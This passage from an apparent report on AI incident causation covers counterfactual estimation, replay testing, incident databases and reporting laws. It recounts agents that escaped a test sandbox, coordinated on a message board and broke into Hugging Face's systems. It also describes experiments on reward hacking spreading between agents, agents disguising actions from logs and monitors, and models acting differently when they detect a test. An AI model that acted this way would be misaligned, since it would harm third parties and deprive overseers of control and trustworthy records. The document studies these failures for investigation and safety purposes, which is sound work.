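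Watson and Beckers also narrow the range by assuming that no hidden circumstance makes the factor or the outcome nearly certain or nearly impossible. In a test based on income data, with age hidden from the analysis, this reduced the width of the range for PN from 0.344 to 0.069. They knew the correct limits on these probabilities because they had built the test, and they warn that wrong limits can produce a range that misses the truth. The assumption would also be much weaker for rare harms. If harm follows one in a million uses on average, its probability must be one in a million or lower in at least some hidden circumstances, so the assumption has little room to rule out probabilities close to zero.

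Even without confounding, a small number of harms leaves a wide margin of error. Suppose the company observes a million conversations with a timeout and a million without, and finds 10 harms in the first group and 1 in the second. A standard exact method gives a 95% interval for PN from about 0.3 to 0.998, so the timeout might have been necessary for fewer than a third of the harms in the first group or for almost all of them.

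Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, found very little earlier work on how much data such estimates need, and developed a general method for calculating it. Their method works best when the probabilities are not close to zero. Calculating PN involves dividing by the probability that the factor and the harm occur together. For rare harms this probability is tiny, so a small error in it can have a large effect on the result.

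Measuring an interaction requires data on uses with both factors, the rarest combination. If A and B are independent and each occurs in one use in a thousand, the company would need a trillion uses to collect a million with both, which would take nearly three years for a chatbot that handles a billion a day. With a million uses of each combination, the company could estimate the interaction of 36 to within about 13 either way, which is enough to show that it exists. But the Shapley shares of 19 and 20 differ by only 1, with a margin of error of more than 4, so the company could not tell which factor deserved the larger share.

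#### Effects in the tail

The most severe harms are the hardest to study because there are so few of them. If a factor makes harms worse, how confidently an extreme harm can be attributed to it depends on the shape of the tail of the severity distribution. *Climate Extreme Event Attribution Using Multivariate Peaks-over-Thresholds Modeling and Counterfactual Theory* (Kiriliouk and Naveau, 2019) shows that PN, the probability that a factor was necessary for an event, approaches 1 for extreme events in an example with a bell curve. PN levels off at a lower value when the tail is heavy, meaning that very large events are less rare than a bell curve would predict.

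Suppose a software fault makes every financial loss 50% larger. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a loss above a given size would have been below it without the fault. If losses follow a bell curve, PN is 0.94 for losses above three standard deviations and 0.997 for those above four and a half. If instead losses twice as large are always a quarter as common, the fault makes losses above any given size 1.5² = 2.25 times as frequent. PN is then 1 − 1/2.25, or about 0.56, however large the loss.

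Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data*, propose a way to estimate an intervention's effect in extreme events when the data contain few of them. In their hurricane example, the intervention is spending on infrastructure, the outcome is economic loss, and wind speed, rainfall and storm surge measure severity. Averaging the effect over only the worst storms would leave little data, and the average could grow without limit as the storms got worse. Tan and colleagues therefore divide the losses by a power of severity, which makes moderate and extreme storms comparable. They estimate the effect of spending on these scaled losses, separately estimate how quickly storms become rarer as severity increases, and combine the two estimates to extrapolate to extreme storms. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, this method worked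 better than standard methods adapted to the task.

Tan and colleagues' method needs a measure of severity that follows a power law and that the intervention doesn't affect. The second condition is reasonable for hurricanes, because spending on flood defences doesn't change the wind. It is much harder to meet for a chatbot, where a fault in the filter can make dangerous conversations more common as well as more damaging. The method would measure only how much more damaging they become.

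## Can the causes be tested by running the system again?

Sometimes they can, and the results are usually better evidence than the records of the original incident. Investigators can often restore software to the moment before an accident, change one factor and run it again, which they can't do with a driver or a patient.

### Replay and factor removal

A replay restores the exact version of the model, its system prompt, its tools and its context, which is everything the model had received up to the point being replayed. Investigators run the restored system many times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, and record how often it fails. They then change only one factor and repeat the runs. The difference between the two failure rates estimates the factor's effect in those circumstances. If the change removes something, researchers call the test factor removal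 or ablation.

For the cleaning-products chatbot, engineers would load the same model, the customer's exact question and an empty lookup result. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 replays produce the dangerous answer, but only 10 of 1,000 do when the engineers restore the safety sheet. The missing sheet raises the rate of dangerous answers by 29 percentage points, give or take 3. The engineers decided which runs got the sheet, so a product recall can't explain this difference, as it might in the company's logs.

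Replay also removes most of the wait for rare circumstances, because it starts with the failed lookup and the unusual question already in place. The engineers only have to measure what happens next.

AI agents are harder to replay because they may take hundreds of steps. Suppose an agent misreads a message at step 12 and deletes a customer's files at step 80. An investigator can correct the message and let the agent continue from step 12. The investigator should not keep steps 13 to 79 as recorded, because the corrected message might have changed all of them. Guessing from the log what the agent would have done gives even weaker evidence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the position in its title that someone has to run the changed version.

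### Testing several factors

If each factor is either present or absent, k factors have 2ᵏ combinations. Three factors have 8, six have 64 and ten have 1,024. At 30 runs per combination, testing all the combinations of ten factors would take 30,720 runs.

The shortcut that needs the fewest conditions is to start with every factor present, as in the incident, and remove one at a time. For six factors, this takes only seven conditions. It finds any factor the harm couldn't have happened without, but it misses factors that can stand in for each other, like the two disabled filters that must both flag an answer to block it. Removing every pair as well would reveal these, but would require 15 more conditions.

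A fractional factorial design tests only some of the combinations, chosen so that each factor is present in half of them. With three factors, it tests four combinations instead of eight. The failure rates here are invented.

| A | B | C | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | absent | absent | 0% |
| absent | present | absent | 0% |
| absent | absent | present | 0% |
| present | present | present | 40% |

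To estimate the effect of A, the analyst averages the two rates with A present and subtracts the average of the two without it:

(0 + 40)/2 − (0 + 0)/2 = 20 percentage points

The same four rates also give the effects of B and C. This takes fewer runs because every run counts towards every estimate.

But suppose that B and C cause the failures together and A does nothing. The table would look the same, and A would seem to matter as much as the others, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Only running the missing combinations could reveal the error, because the rate would also be 40% with B and C present and A absent. Small designs rely on interactions being weak, which is a poor assumption for rare harms.

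Testing a larger fraction of the combinations is safer. With six factors, testing a well-chosen half of the 64 combinations is enough to estimate each factor's separate effect and every interaction between two factors, as long as interactions among four or more are negligible. A sensible plan is to test a small fraction first to find the likely causes, and then test every combination of those.

### What evidence a replay needs

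Ezell and colleagues list the information that investigators of AI agents need, in three categories.

| Category | Main contents | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of the model and the code around it, including prompts, web pages, written reasoning, actions and times | The context |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, random seeds, records of changes, and access to the model itself | The system |
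| Tool information | Tool versions, permissions, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after use | The surroundings |

A random seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices. Like access to the model, seeds and other settings are useful mainly for running the system again to reconstruct an incident, so a company that keeps records only to explain incidents on paper could easily leave them out.

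The agent's log omits some necessary facts. An agent that shops online may record screenshots of each page, but these might not show that its user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend also recording details such as the contents of the shopping cart and how the agent gained access to an account.

Logs also expire. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they normally stored nothing. There are good privacy reasons for limiting storage, but a harm discovered after six months may be impossible to replay. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies can extend when an investigation begins, and a longer one for risky uses such as financial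 decisions. They also suggest that incident reports include only redacted logs, and that investigators get fuller ones on request.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented recent attempt to explain a serious AI failure concerns a developer's internal tests, not a product in public use. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so that the results would show their full abilities. The models, running as agents, got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, played a smaller part.

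The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of difficult cybersecurity tasks. They were supposed to work separately, but they found a shared place to leave messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems.

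OpenAI named six main factors in its technical report and in a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The evidence for them varies greatly. An association shows only that two things occurred together. A retrospective judgement is a conclusion, reached after the events, about what influenced them or would have changed them. An experiment changes something and measures the result.

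| Factor | OpenAI's evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded cheating | Complex cheating increased during training, and some of it earned rewards | Association |
| Persistence on impossible tasks | Unsolved tasks dominated the agents' discussions | Association |
| Unplanned contact between agents | Agents shared discoveries, and serious cases of unauthorised contact had increased during training | Association |
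| Goals adopted from other agents | Some agents changed course after reading others' messages | Retrospective judgement |
| Missing safeguards and monitoring | Later tests of the production safeguards, and of monitors on recorded activity | Experiment for some safeguards, retrospective judgement for monitoring |
| No adequate response to early signals | Staff saw warning signs from late May | Retrospective judgement |

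#### The associations

The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Frustration with impossible tasks is one explanation. Another is that agents with unsolved tasks had more time to find the board, because an agent that solves its task can stop. OpenAI also found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to take part. This is closer to an experiment because OpenAI set the limits, but it doesn't separate persistence from opportunity. A replay could separate them by giving agents solvable and impossible tasks and making them all work for the same length of time.

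The tasks that no model has solved may also not be the same as the tasks that are impossible. METR cites the benchmark authors' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw, which is more than the 22% that no model had solved. Models may sometimes have reached a correct answer in another way.

The evidence about training comes from searches of OpenAI's records. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward. OpenAI says such rewards "may have contributed" to the later behaviour. Testing this directly would require training the model again without those rewards.

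#### The retrospective judgements

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests. When it later ran them on the recorded activity, it concluded that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved the monitors with hindsight, specifically to catch this type of behaviour, so the result probably overstates how well they would have worked in July.

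An alert also prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In late May, one team saw the agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both emphasise these missed signals.

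Later events suggest that a limited response would not have been enough. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI removed exposed credentials, blocked some weaknesses and rebuilt the affected service, which erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had created a new board by the next day. Stopping the tests would have prevented the breach. A response in May might have done more than the July repairs, because the main model was still in training then and some of that training took place while the first board existed.

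The claim that agents adopted one another's goals rests on transcripts. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems outside its task, then continued after another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline on a message board. Other agents read the board and refused to take part. The order of events suggests that the message influenced the hesitant agent, and replaying that agent with and without the message would test this directly.

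#### The experiment

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models compromise systems outside their assigned task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, this rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the system prompt and surrounding code from its public products. If this result applied to the incident, the probability of necessity for the missing prompt and code would be about 0.99.

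That is the strongest causal evidence in OpenAI's account, but it leaves several questions unanswered. OpenAI changed the prompt and the surrounding code together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The phrase "can drop" also suggests that the reduction was not always so large. And OpenAI had withdrawn the main research model even from its own researchers, so the test probably used other models.

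Because agents recruited one another, a 100-fold drop would not necessarily have reduced the number attacking Hugging Face from 700 to seven. Seven agents might have grown to hundreds, or there might have been too few to start a message board. Replaying one agent can't show which would have happened. OpenAI described the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages between agents. Testing that claim would require running whole populations of agents, with and without each factor.

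### Six days of outside access

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, and they spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, though it accepted free computing credits.

The investigation covered only a period set by OpenAI, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It did not cover how the behaviour originated in training, how effective the safeguards were, or how OpenAI responded. The investigators couldn't run the main model. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except as noted in its report. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that it didn't want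 to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction.

Even this limited access changed the explanation. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a primary driver of the attack, but METR found that the agents already had a way to produce the expected answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They assumed it would reject answers obtained in the wrong way. It made no such check, so they could have passed without attacking anyone. This false assumption was arguably another contributing factor, and it would be easy to test by adding a sentence about scoring to the agents' instructions. Outsiders would first need the original instructions, but OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

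METR had asked for much more access in a proposal published shortly before the first visit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the most serious incidents. They would be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The most thorough investigations would also involve removing parts of the training data and retraining the model to see what changed. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

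Companies have little obligation to allow such tests. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail or let the outside researchers in. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. The duty may therefore not cover the research model behind most of the attack.

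### Experiments on groups of agents

Researchers can study some of the same factors in smaller systems that they fully control. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, recording the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. They were instructed not to cheat and to report any task they couldn't complete.

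Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 33% did in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen any teammate's work. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 team agents did. Most of the difference was therefore due to the sentence, not teamwork, and comparing teams with individuals would not have shown this.

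Seeing another agent cheat had an even larger effect. When the shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid changed parts of the record to find out why. Together, two of his experiments cover all four combinations of two factors, the label "accepted" and the sentence about acceptance.

| | Sentence present | Sentence removed |
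|---|---|---|
| Labels present | 81 of 84 cheated (96%) | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| Labels removed | 74 of 84 (88%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |

Removing the labels cut cheating by 8 percentage points, and removing the sentence cut it by 15. Removing both cut it by 32, more than the sum of the separate effects. But with only 84 agents per version, the margin of error on that excess is about 15 points, so the two factors may not interact at all. Detecting interactions usually takes far more runs than detecting separate effects, even when the behaviour is common.

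Most agents still cheated when both signs of approval were removed, so approval can't be the whole explanation. The record also showed them a method that worked, which may be why rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

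Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker than the ones above because Vaid did not control which agents had cheating neighbours, which depended on how cheating spread. Vaid did control the warnings from honest agents, which kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

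These results make it more plausible that contact between agents contributed to the Hugging Face incident, but they don't establish it. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Results also varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Agents can also behave worse in teams without copying anyone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, using five Anthropic models. One task was to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. The researchers ran each setup about 30 times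 per model and measured the share of sepsis cases the software caught.

Teams built less safe software than single agents, but the gap varied greatly between models. Teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points less than single agents, while the difference with Sonnet 4.6 was about 1 point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's behaviour on one task therefore did not reliably predict its behaviour on another.

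Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. When they put one agent in charge of safety, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by 26 percentage points on average. It rose by 15 points when the manager wrote a safety document. Using both remedies raised it by 32 points, less than the 42 expected from adding the two effects, possibly because a team that already catches most cases has less room to improve. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help.

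The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone leaves a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software, notice the danger or try to fix it. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced a single agent's estimated advantage from 24 points to 4, though the behaviours explained the gap much less well for the news task. The reduction supports the explanation, but the researchers didn't assign the behaviours at random. An AI model identified them from transcripts, and it had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its judgements despite instructions to rely only on quotations. The evidence for the remedies is stronger, because the researchers chose which teams received them.

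### Letting AI find the error

Reading the transcripts of hundreds of agents is slow, so researchers are trying to automate the search for the step that caused a failure. The Who&When benchmark, published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs by groups of agents, each labeled with the agent responsible and the first decisive error. Zhang and colleagues, who created it, reported that their best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

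Those figures are old by AI standards. The runs came from systems built on GPT-4o, and newer models are probably much better at analysing them. The labels are also a problem, because they record which step someone thought was decisive after reading the transcript, and labellers did not have to check whether correcting that step would have made the run succeed.

A successor, Who&When Pro, uses interventions instead. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. But a random change later in the run, rather than the inserted error, could have caused the failure, so repeated runs would be more convincing than one. Each case also has only one inserted error, whereas the harms in this report usually have several interacting causes.

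Newer tests are also more careful about scoring. *DeFA* (2026) gives separate scores for finding the exact step and for coming within one or three steps of it, and notes that some cases have more than one acceptable answer. *BLADE* (2026) removed information from the benchmark files that would have revealed where the errors were, and withheld the correct answers to the tasks. Both precautions make the test more like a real investigation. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of 100 failures from another benchmark because the agents had not caused them, so a method that must always blame an agent would have been wrong about all 12.

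When METR investigated a real incident, its researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze the material. This let them cover far more than they could have read themselves. But one of the model's agents missed a large amount of data while drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR found no case of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

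### When a replay can't settle the question

The simplest problem is chance. If a failure occurs in 5% of replays, there is a 36% chance that it won't occur in any of 20 replays. Fixing the random seed doesn't always help, because tiny rounding differences between computers can change one word and then everything that follows. Comparing failure rates over many runs deals with this if the failure is common enough to measure.

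The model may no longer exist, or no one may be allowed to run it. OpenAI disabled and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face incident, a reasonable precaution that made the most useful replays impossible. A substitute model can give a completely different result, as Vaid's comparison of models shows.

The surroundings also change as websites disappear, companies fix weaknesses and users revoke passwords. Investigators could restore the messages on the agents' board, but they could not easily restore the hundreds of other agents who were replying to them. The records may also be false or incomplete. METR estimates that at least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised, apparently as small experiments, and many were missing some activity. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as other critical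 security systems.

A model may also respond to signs that it is in a test. The agents at OpenAI wrote at length about how the benchmark would score them. If a replay looks artificial, a model might behave better than it would with real users, or take risks because nothing seems to be at stake. Removing a factor can make the situation look less real, and the investigator may then mistake the effect of the lost realism for the effect of the factor.

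Some failures are too rare to study by replay, even in the original circumstances. Distinguishing a rate of 10 per million from 1 per million takes roughly a million runs of each version. By the rule of three, 3,000 replays without a failure rule out only rates above about one in a thousand. Researchers can make failures more common by using harder tasks or stronger pressure, as Vaid did with impossible problems, but a factor that matters under those conditions may matter less in ordinary use.

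Finally, investigators can rerun a chatbot, but they can only simulate the person who used it. Platformer describes a study in which Transluce, an AI evaluation lab, tested several generations of chatbots on 690,853 simulated users in distress. GPT-4o explicitly endorsed suicide in 2% of cases, while current models from leading developers never did. GPT-4o encouraged delusions in 82% of conversations, compared with about 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such a study can measure how changing the model affects what vulnerable people are likely to read. For a case like Adam Raine's, it could estimate how often the chatbot would have given a better answer, but not whether that answer would have saved him.

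## What can be learned from many incidents at once?

A replay tests the causes of one failure, and usually only the developer can run it. Anyone can read the public collections of AI incidents, which now cover thousands of cases. They are good evidence that a kind of failure can happen, and they sometimes show what several failures had in common. They are much weaker evidence of how much any factor raises the risk, mainly because they leave out the uses that went well.

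### The three main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository both depend on human editors. The public can submit cases to either, and the AIID encourages submissions with a leaderboard. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor instead scans reputable news media and groups reports that seem to describe the same event.

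In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three. They removed OECD records in which no harm occurred or AI did not contribute, merged duplicates, and treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. This left 9,001 AI incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. The OECD monitor supplied 6,129 of them, so a researcher using only the two edited collections would have missed most of the cases.

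Information about causes is patchier. The AIID hosts several of the classification schemes described earlier, but according to Sidhu and colleagues nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Researchers who want to count causes therefore have to read the articles behind each record and assign their own codes, or have a language model do it.

### Incidents compared with company filings

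Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these disclosures covered the harms that the companies' AI systems later caused. Two language models sorted the incidents into 24 types of risk, and did the same for every passage about AI in 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident.

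For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Companies disclosed the risk by that filing for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Some companies list more risks than others, so the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within each year to see what chance would produce. By chance, companies would have disclosed the risk in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of harms to society. The actual figures were 62% and 1%, so chance alone does not explain the gap.

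The codes in this study describe the kind of harm, not its cause, but the results show how little causal evidence companies volunteer. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents themselves. Where a company had already disclosed the type of risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after an incident (45% of cases) or changed it without adding anything about that risk (44%). The study omits private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, Google's parent.

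### Incidents involving children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at what went wrong. They collected 1,331 reported incidents in which someone under 18 was harmed or plausibly could have been, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. They assigned each incident one "failure mode", which they defined as the proximal mechanism most directly implicated in the harm.

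| Failure mode | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Human, organisational and deployment failures | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour and technical failures | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

The largest category, with 398 incidents, was "violation of contextual norms". In one example, a chatbot that Snap added to its messaging app discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

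Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing models cannot by itself anticipate the harms most often documented for children. That is plausible, but they did not record how any of the systems had performed in tests, so their data do not fully support the study's title. The main category is also too broad to show how a harm happened, since almost any AI system that harms a child has violated some norm about how to treat children.

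The coders found it hard to tell failure modes apart. On a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement about failure modes was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, below the usual threshold of 0.80 for firm conclusions. Jiao and colleagues therefore call their findings on failure modes provisional and make no causal claims.

### How one code hides an interaction

In 2025 an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded the case as a reliability failure, one of the 196 model and technical failures in their count. They noted that no human had to confirm the alarm before the armed response, but they did not count this. They called the model's error ordinary and attributed the severity to the procedure around it, so the count includes only the factor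 they considered less important.

Suppose that coders assign one cause to each of 100 incidents, and record 60 model errors and 40 missing human checks. Two very different situations could produce those totals.

| What really happened | Incidents prevented by fixing the model | Incidents prevented by adding a check |
|---|---|---|
| Each incident had only the recorded cause | 60 | 40 |
| Every incident needed both causes | 100 | 100 |

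In the second situation, the 60 and the 40 show only which cause the coders happened to choose. A company that could afford only one repair would fix the model in both situations, although a human check might be far cheaper and work just as well.

Jiao and colleagues also argue that severe harms have a "multifactor structure", partly because each major category of harm contains several different failure modes. But a category would also contain several failure modes if each incident had a single cause that varied between incidents. The few cases they describe in full are better evidence.

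Recording every known factor would preserve the combinations, and researchers could then look for interactions with a method that epidemiologists call a case-only design. Suppose that factors A and B occur independently in ordinary use. The analyst multiplies the number of incidents with both factors by the number with neither, then divides by the number with only A times the number with only B. The answer is how many times larger the combined effect is than the product of the separate effects. With the rates from the cleaning-products example, it would be

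(40 × 1) ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 6.7

and the answer would be the same however common or rare each factor was. If the factors tend to occur together in ordinary use, as they would after a product recall, the method exaggerates the interaction. It also can't show how much either factor raises the risk alone.

### The missing uses without harm

Learning whether a factor raises the risk of harm requires a comparison with ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations and causes 100 harms, 60 of them in conversations on phones. A reporter could truthfully write that most of the harms involved phones, but whether phone conversations were riskier than others depends on how many of the million took place on phones.

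| Share of all conversations on phones | Harms per 10,000 on phones | Harms per 10,000 elsewhere | Risk on phones compared with elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 0.5 | six times as high |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | the same |
| 90% | 0.67 | 4 | one-sixth |

In the middle row, phones appear in 60% of harms and in 60% of all use, so their share of harms doesn't measure risk. An incident database contains only the 100 harms, which are consistent with all three rows. The same limitation applies to the 15% of child-related incidents that Jiao and colleagues coded as model failures. That share could reflect reliable models, or unreliable ones that few children used.

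A developer could solve this problem by checking a random sample of a few thousand ordinary conversations, rather than all million, to estimate how many took place on phones. Epidemiologists often use a similar method, comparing people who have a disease with a sample of people who don't. Outsiders usually have no way to sample the conversations.

### Which harms become records, and how accurately

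Most harms enter these collections only after a journalist, a lawyer or a regulator takes an interest. Suppose two faults cause 1,000 harms each. One endangers children and makes the news one time in 10, while the other causes billing errors and makes the news one time in 200. A database built from news reports would contain about 100 cases of the first and five of the second.

Real selection is harder to measure. Jiao and colleagues warn that reporting favours sudden and alarming events over harms that build up slowly, such as a child's growing dependence on a chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues add that large companies in English-speaking countries receive too much of the attention. Selection can also make factors appear to interact. A story about a lonely teenager who talked for months to a flattering chatbot is more newsworthy than one with only the loneliness or only the flattery. Databases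 may therefore contain too many cases that combine both, and a case-only analysis would then show an interaction that reflects journalists' preferences rather than an effect on risk.

Duplicates make the evidence look stronger than it is. Both studies tried to remove them, but Jiao and colleagues note that repositories may still record related events separately and that one product can generate many incidents. If a single faulty app led to 200 reports, its fault could look like a widespread problem. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings, so the habits of a few firms strongly influence the results.

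The records can also be incomplete or wrong about what happened. Cruise's early public statements about its robotaxi crash left out the dragging, so anyone who coded the causes from news stories based on those statements would have missed it. High agreement between coders doesn't rule out this kind of error, because two people who read the same inaccurate article will probably agree. In the study of company filings, the main language model agreed very closely with a human coder (0.92 on a similar scale), but both worked from the same public accounts. Basic facts were often missing as well. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents, the researchers had no date for when the harm began and used the date in the database instead. Without the actual date, it is impossible to work out which factor came first.

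### What official reports ask about causes

Companies know much more than journalists about their own failures, so mandatory reporting could in principle supply the missing evidence. The main schemes differ in who must report, what triggers a report and how much detail about causes they require.

| Scheme | Binding on | Trigger | Information about causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | providers of high-risk systems | death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | what went wrong and the likely cause, with root causes to follow in a final report |
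| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | companies that sign it | serious incidents | chain of events and root cause analysis, in the third draft |
| OECD's 29 criteria | nobody | AI incidents | direct cause or contributing factor; misuse, overreliance or human error; failures in data, model or system |
| California's SB 53 | developers of frontier models | four kinds of "critical safety incident" | the definition covers what happened, not why |

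The OECD's criteria are the most useful for studying interactions, because they also cover how people were using the system and whether several systems were involved. But they are only a recommended format. The European Commission's form starts with two open questions about what went wrong and why. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the answers to such questions can be uninformative unless a proper investigation follows.

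Brief first reports are reasonable given the deadlines. Article 73 allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases, while the official investigation of the Tempe crash took 20 months. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) makes a more serious criticism, that the draft guidelines for Article 73 assumed each incident results from one system and one occurrence. In the German fuel market, for example, pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any explicit coordination. A company that had to name one faulty system in such a case could not answer correctly.

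#### Which duties apply now

Whether Article 73 has any practical effect yet is unclear. Under *Article 113* of the original Act, most provisions were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force, amending the Act to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, these rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the amendment leaves all other dates unchanged, which suggests that the reporting duty may have started on time. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and companies may argue that no system has that status until the postponed rules apply.

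The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the amendment did not suspend them, but their reach is still uncertain. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that similar incidents in future may escape the duty. A reporting system that worked well would already have given the Commission the number of safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026, the Commission asked both companies for that number, where the incidents affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

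California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Sidhu and colleagues report that New York has adopted the same definition.

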